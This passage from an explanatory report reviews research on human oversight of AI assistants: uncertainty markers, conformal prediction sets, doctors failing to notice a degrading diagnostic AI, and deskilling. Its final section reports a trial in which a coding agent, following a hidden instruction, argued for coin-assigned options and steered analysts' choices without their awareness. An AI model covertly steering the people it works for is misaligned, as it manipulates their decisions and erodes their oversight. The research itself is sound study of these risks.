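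Random hedges would not help users of a more accurate assistant. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, the limit would be about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but most organisations would want an assistant that is right far more often than that, so they need hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's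 actual users.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and developers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Readers normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared such estimates with readers' own in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

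The models' internal estimates separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information. Participants who read those explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made this worse. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation. An analyst reading a five-paragraph rationale may miss uncertainty that would have been clear in one sentence.

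Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They had already collected responses to answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and they kept only those where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Because this was a reanalysis of existing data, participants never used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. Such a system might work better, since people could learn over time to trust its hedges.

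Accuracy did not improve, however. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants chose the right answer 51% of the time and the model 52%. When participants rejected the model's answer on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They lacked the specialist knowledge to do better, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Kim's participants could search the internet, which may explain why hedges improved their answers.

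Any marker based on a model's confidence also depends on that confidence being lower when the model is likely to be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A high share means the model mostly guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

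Two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly can differ in how often they answer the other 400 wrongly instead of declining. At a rate of 60%, a model would give 240 wrong answers and decline 160 questions. At 5%, it would give 20 wrong answers and decline 380, leaving an analyst far fewer errors to catch. But the rate doesn't directly measure the quality of an uncertainty marker, because a system could still attach a low confidence percentage to a guess. An organisation choosing an assistant would need to test the assistant's displayed confidence on the organisation's own cases.

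### Percentages and joint accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested well-calibrated confidence scores. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether someone in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, each time giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, as a number out of ten.

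When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw its confidence score switched to its prediction significantly more often. Without the score, participants followed the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the score therefore improved trust calibration, meaning that people relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. But their final predictions were not significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

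This is probably because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was unsure, participants were even less accurate than the AI, so relying on their own judgement did not help. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

A short calculation shows why a percentage alone could not help. Divide the cases into groups by the AI's confidence. Let w_g be the share of cases in group g, a_g the AI's accuracy there and h_g the person's accuracy. If people use only the displayed confidence to decide whom to follow, the best joint accuracy they can reach is

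Σ w_g × max(a_g, h_g)

If the AI is more accurate than the person in every group, the larger number is always a_g, so the best strategy is to follow the AI every time. The person can improve on the AI only by being more accurate in some group or by knowing something about an individual case that the AI doesn't.

Suppose the assistant is right on 60% of the alerts it is least sure of, and these are a quarter of the total. An analyst who has only the same login history might be right on 55% of them, so taking over would lower accuracy. An analyst who can phone the employee might be right on 85%, so taking over would raise overall accuracy by about six percentage points. In that case, the uncertainty marker helps by showing the analyst which employees to phone.

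Zhang and colleagues tried to create this kind of advantage by giving some participants a fact that the AI lacked, the person's marital status. This made no significant difference, but the extra fact was of little use, since leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where people were about as accurate as the AI, teams in which people saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone.

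### Sets of answers and conformal prediction

An assistant can list every answer that remains plausible instead of attaching a percentage to one. The list is long when the assistant is uncertain and has only one answer when it is confident. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen percentage of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard version, which works with any model.

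For example, an assistant might sort impossible-traveller alerts into four causes: a company server, real travel, a shared password or a thief. The security team wants the right cause to appear in at least 90% of the assistant's sets of answers.

1. Collect 99 past alerts with known causes that the model has not seen in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true cause from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
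3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. The general rule is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For each new alert, list every cause whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 15%. If an alert's probabilities are 70% for a company server, 20% for travel, 7% for theft and 3% for a shared password, the set contains the server and travel. If the server's probability is 93%, the set contains only the server.

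The method works because the new alert is just another draw from the same supply. If we rank its score for the true cause among the 99 old scores, it is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions. In 90 of them, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true cause. More generally,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

apart from complications with tied scores. With 99 calibration cases, the probability is between 90% and 91%. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will need longer lists to achieve it. It does not hold if new alerts differ systematically from the old ones, as they might when thieves change their methods.

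### An average guarantee

The 90% is an average over all the collections of calibration cases the team might have gathered, so the true rate for any one collection may be higher or lower. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of that rate is about three percentage points, according to a formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). A team could therefore easily have sets that contain the right answer only 87% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take about 900 cases.

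The guarantee is also an average over new cases, which matters more when errors are rare and serious. Of the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example, 20 were genuine attacks. Sets that left out the right answer for all 20 attacks and for 80 harmless alerts would still include it for 90% of alerts. Even a 98% guarantee would allow the sets to miss every attack. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Without them, a set is certain to include the right answer only if it lists every possible answer.

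A team can get a separate guarantee for genuine attacks by calibrating on attacks alone, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, but it would then need 99 known attacks. At 20 attacks a day, collecting them would take a week of alerts, provided that somebody had found every attack. The collection is most likely to lack attacks that both the assistant and the analysts missed.

Sets also leave the final decision open. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the theory behind them doesn't settle how people should best use them. A set that lists a company server and travel as possible explanations doesn't show which is more likely, or how unlikely theft must be before the team can ignore it. Sets are even less informative when the analyst can only close or escalate, because a set with both options shows only that the assistant couldn't rule either out.

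### Experiments with sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying size. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

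People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. The conformal sets were also shorter on average, so the trial can't separate the effect of conveying uncertainty from the effect of leaving fewer answers to choose from. People gained most when the set contained a single answer, which suggests that they benefited largely from following the model when it was confident.

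On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people who were given its sets of answers. On the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time. The model was weak on certain objects, such as batteries and buckets, and its sets tended to make people worse at recognising them than they were without help. An organisation's average accuracy could therefore rise while its analysts got worse at one type of case.

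In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should be allowed to reject the set. They had 2,751 participants sort pictures into 16 categories. Some had to choose an answer from the set, while others could select "Other" and give a different one. Those who had to stay within the set were more accurate at every useful set size. On their own, participants were right 76% of the time, while the model was right 84.8% of the time, so people who overruled it were probably often wrong.

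This result conflicts with the analyst's authority to refuse. If a set omits the right answer, an analyst who must choose from it will sign a wrong one. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say a set causes harm when it leads someone to a wrong answer who would have been right without it. They developed a way to limit how often this happens, but found a trade-off between reducing harm and improving accuracy.

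A bank could reasonably accept some of this harm in exchange for fewer errors overall. But whoever chose the error rate would then have to answer for cases where the right option was missing, because the analyst could not have selected it. The bank would also struggle to argue that the analyst had meaningful involvement in the decision about the customer in those cases.

### Behaviour and accuracy

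Every marker in the experiments changed what people believed or did, but only some improved the final answers.

| Study | Marker | Effect on behaviour or beliefs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges | Less agreement with the AI | Higher |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges | No significant change overall, but less agreement with hedged answers | No significant change |
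| Steyvers and colleagues | Phrases matched to the model's confidence | Better estimates of when it was right | No improvement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Percentages | More reliance when the AI was confident | No significant change |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Conformal sets | People chose from the set about as often as it was right | Higher |

Accuracy rose when people could look for the answer elsewhere, as in Kim's experiment, or when the uncertainty marker gave them good answers to choose from, as in Cresswell's. It did not rise when people knew an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Uncertainty markers are therefore most promising for analysts who can check an answer by opening a file, phoning a customer or asking a colleague.

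The participants in these experiments were members of the public, mostly recruited online, and a working analyst may have more relevant knowledge. Studies of professionals offer only indirect evidence. Feedzai's fraud analysts saw a risk score, and the primary care doctors in the skin disease study saw the AI's confidence with its prediction. But neither study compared the same recommendation with and without the score or confidence, so we can't tell what effect showing it had.

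### When nearly every case carries a warning

A warning on almost every case has the same weakness as the constant 80% marker, because it doesn't help the analyst decide where to look. In the earlier example, an analyst who reviewed 90 of the 900 recommended closures at random caught a missed attack about once every five days. If the assistant flags 90 closures as uncertain, including both of the day's missed attacks, an analyst who reviews those 90 carefully can find both. If it flags 810, including both attacks, an analyst who reviews 90 of those at random will find one about every four and a half days, which is hardly better than with no warnings.

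People may also stop responding to warnings that are usually false alarms, much as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. None of the experiments on hedges lasted long enough to test this. But participants in Kim's study were less willing to use the system again when half its answers carried a first-person hedge (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers), and one called it "very non-committal".

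A vendor may still prefer to warn too often, since it can answer any complaint by pointing to the warning. Some of Kim's participants suspected this, and one thought the system hedged to "absolve it of responsibility" for mistakes. The analyst would then be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for approving an answer marked as doubtful when hundreds of others they approved had the same mark.

The organisation can avoid this by matching the number of warnings to the time available for review. A team that can properly review 90 closures a day would have the assistant flag the 90 it is least sure of. The team should also check a few unflagged closures at random, because the assistant will not flag mistakes it is confident about. It can plant cases with wrong recommendations to measure what share of mistakes the assistant flags and what share of the flagged ones analysts catch. If the assistant flags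 80% and analysts catch 75% of those, the warnings lead analysts to 60% of the mistakes, and the team can see whether to improve the flagging or the review.

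## Doctors with a failing assistant: training, judging first and being held to account

An assistant that has worked well for months can start to fail, for instance after a software fault or a change in the kind of patients a hospital treats. Hospitals often rely on the doctors who use it to notice. The experiments on explanations and uncertainty markers can't show whether doctors would notice, because the AI's accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

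### An AI that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in its developers' tests, but had edited its recommendations so that they got worse with each block of ten recordings.

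| Block | AI right | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

The screen also showed each heartbeat as a graph. In the last block, the graph came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

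The doctors' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, the doctors rejected 58% of its recommendations there, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The recordings had not become noticeably harder, since the doctors who classified them first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Many of these doctors then changed a correct initial answer to the wrong one.

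Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, where 3 means neutral.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: doctors using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than doctors alone. In the first block, doctors using the AI did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors without it.

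### Why so few doctors noticed

The doctors who classified first became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, though they call this interpretation tentative.

Deferring to the AI can be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 224. The AI will be right in 192 of these and the doctor in 32, so a doctor who defers whenever they disagree will be right 96% of the time instead of 80%.

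An unusually high number of disagreements should raise suspicion. This doctor should disagree with the AI about twice in every ten cases. If the AI is wrong every time, they will disagree about eight times in ten. If the AI were still 96% accurate, that many disagreements would happen by chance only about once in 5,500 sets of ten. A doctor who considers each recording separately may never notice this, but software can count the disagreements if it stores the answer the doctor gave before seeing the recommendation. Asking doctors to judge first could therefore help a hospital discover a failing AI even if it doesn't improve the doctors' final answers.

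The procedure did not include telling the doctors which answers were right, so apart from the mismatched graphs, their main clue was disagreement. Feedback might have helped, but doctors don't always learn from it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to judge a treatment for a fictitious disease after an AI had labelled each patient as highly sensitive to the treatment or not. According to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

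The heart-sound experiment was artificial in several ways. The doctors could not examine a patient or check other information, such as vital signs. The AI's performance also got worse quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs. They expect oversight to be harder in a hospital, where doctors are tired and short of time. But a doctor who can order another test can use it to settle a disagreement, which these participants could not do.

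### Judging before seeing the advice

In the last block, the doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the doctors who judged first to resist bad advice better. Requiring a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. Other forms include checklists and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

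That difference is little more than one recording per doctor. The published averages and their spread give a 95% confidence interval for the last block alone that runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The result is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help much than that it did harm.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

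| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| Suggestion after cognitive forcing | 27% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. If the effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with an AI that was right much more than 80% of the time, though it might still be worthwhile where the AI's mistakes are especially harmful. Forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, and participants tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

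In both experiments, people given wrong advice did worse than people given none, even when they had to think first. The results on the benefit of forcing people to think first may differ because the comparison groups differed. Buçinca's participants could copy a ready-made answer without studying the photograph, so there was plenty of inattention to correct. In Schlicker's experiment, doctors in every group had to classify a recording they had just heard.

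The mistakes also differed in how easy they were to check. Buçinca's AI overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see on the plate. A doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur can only replay the same sound, so deferring to a system described as 96% accurate seems reasonable. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also combined three kinds of forcing, only one of which required an answer first, although they found no significant differences among the three.

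Other studies are divided on whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. In the skin disease study by Columbia DBMI's Orson Xu and colleagues, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, particularly if it came with a written explanation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial is more informative about working with a good assistant than about noticing when an assistant is wrong.

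Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses could influence the AI's. When the AI received the doctor's diagnoses with the case, its list included all of the doctor's initial suggestions in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

### What training does not prevent

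A hospital could also train doctors to recognise bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

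Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations altered in three cases scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from those three cases, the doctors would have lost about 28 points on each. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of doctors in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

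The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. It can't show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course. It also can't show exactly how much harm the errors did, because the comparison group received correct advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help than a doctor in that group. Separating the harm from the missing help would require a third group without AI.

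Pointing out doubtful answers may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

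This is more direct evidence than the earlier studies offered that uncertainty markers can help professionals. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors benefited from software that could often detect the planted errors. If all the models shared a mistake, the traffic light would be green.

### How far experience protects

Experienced doctors have more knowledge with which to check the AI's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI but were chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

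| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. The very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others when the suggestions were wrong, but still got more than half of their ratings wrong. There were only five of them, and the experiment didn't measure how well anyone rated the same images without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as reasons to investigate further. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no detectable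 difference, though only 11 of the 48 participants were past the resident stage.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes how trainee radiologists responded to wrong estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed their recommendation for what to do next to match the wrong estimate. A supervisor who checked only the category would have missed these errors.

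### Answering for the process or the outcome

The heart-sound researchers collected their data anonymously and did not require the doctors to justify their answers to anyone. The experiment therefore tested oversight without accountability in Bovens's sense. Doctors who expected to be questioned might have been more careful.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this idea with students in a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students held accountable for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not show the same benefit. A hospital or insurer that holds its reviewers accountable mainly for speed may therefore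 not make them more careful.

Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier study by the same group, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). Telling them they would be accountable had no clear effect, but pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling.

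People can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process they used to reach it. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after forming an opinion tend to defend what they have already decided.

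Judging doctors only by outcomes could make them defer more to an AI. A doctor who misses a murmur has an excuse if they followed a system advertised as 96% accurate, but not if they overrode it. If supervisors also ask about the process, doctors must explain in either case what they heard and why they kept or changed their first answer. People can learn to write an acceptable explanation without doing the work, but a supervisor can partly guard against this by checking explanations against stored first answers and, where the truth later becomes known, against the outcome.

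Even a doctor who explains every decision well may not notice that the AI is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, since they can monitor results across many patients and doctors. A hospital could make a named person responsible for investigating any rise in disagreements, instead of blaming each doctor for failing to notice.

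### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Engineers automate work because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely do the work by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

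*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of this loss in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that points out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) reported a drop of about 20%, which is the relative change. The absolute drop was six patients in every 100.

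The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and had no comparison centres that never introduced AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when nothing on the screen prompted them. The results cover only a few months, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

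The possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of AI. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the AI always works, a hospital could be much better off even if its doctors lose some skill. But if they do lose skill, the hospital would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable, and its doctors would be less able to notice if the AI began to miss growths.

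Bainbridge suggested letting operators work by hand for part of each shift. Requiring doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's may serve the same purpose, and Schlicker and colleagues think it could preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take extra time. A hospital could also do some colonoscopies without AI and track the detection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, it would need about 820 such examinations in each period, and those patients would go without the AI's help. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this problem, but it would only show whether they recognise a growth on the screen, not whether they would have steered the camera to it.

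## Analysts steered by an AI agent: who made the judgement calls

Many professional decisions have no single right answer. Competent analysts evaluating a public programme, for example, can reasonably disagree about what to measure and whom to compare. A hospital can eventually find out whether a doctor was right to follow an AI's judgement about whether a heartbeat was normal, but nobody can count overreliance when neither option is wrong. Researchers can instead measure how much an AI's preference determines what people choose. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this at Anthropic, which makes the AI agent tested.

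### A farm advisory programme and five coin flips

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% of its members had enrolled. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

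The estimate depended on four analytical choices. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
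| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more | 90% |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |

Every option is defensible. A farm that buys more fertiliser may harvest more per hectare but not per dollar, so the right measure depends on whether land or money is scarce. Difference-in-differences compares the change in enrolled farms after joining with the change in other farms over the same period. This method suits some data better than a direct comparison, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

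For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had a hidden instruction to make the best honest case for its assigned side. It could not falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

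### Why 50% means no influence

The trial's estimand, the quantity it set out to estimate, is the difference that the agent's preference makes to the probability of choosing a given option, A:

effect = P(A | agent favours A) − P(A | agent favours B)

Suppose all analysts ignore the agent, and 80% of them prefer yield per hectare. Then 80% agree with the agent when the coin selects yield per hectare, and 20% agree when it selects yield per cost. The average is 50%, and it would be the same however popular either option was, because the coin flip doesn't depend on what analysts prefer.

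Analysts agreed with the agent on 86% of the four choices. The average effect across the four was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Both figures express the same result, because with a fair coin the agreement rate is 50% plus half the effect. If no analyst chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, about 72% of the choices would have changed if the coin had landed the other way. The remaining 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent by luck.

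### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). With about 25 analysts on each side, the gap amounts to four or five people, so the trial neither establishes nor rules out an effect of that size. The agent's effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate was 23 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

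By that stage there was little left to decide, because the estimate either cleared the board's threshold or did not. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the sides that the coin had assigned on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With so few people, the analysis may exaggerate the connection. Still, if an organisation delegates the technical details to an agent and reserves the recommendation for a person, those details may largely settle the recommendation before the person makes it.

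### Views that analysts lacked or gave up

Cornelißen (2026), citing the full paper, reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent stated its position before the analyst did on 77% of the decisions. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it.

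A ready answer may also stop people from noticing that they have no view. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. People with AI access answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the problem without removing it.

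Analysts often adopted the agent's view even when they had already stated their own. In 38 cases in the farm trial, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, an effect of 53 percentage points in the registered analysis. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short sentence. Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

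### Rationales written afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they then explained each choice without access to the conversation, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

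The analysts were not necessarily lying. The questionnaire asked why they preferred one option, and people naturally repeat arguments they find convincing. Some overlap would also occur without any influence, because there are only a few standard reasons for using difference-in-differences. The evidence that the agent shaped the choices comes from the coin flips. A reader would rarely have learned about the agent's role from the analysts' explanations.

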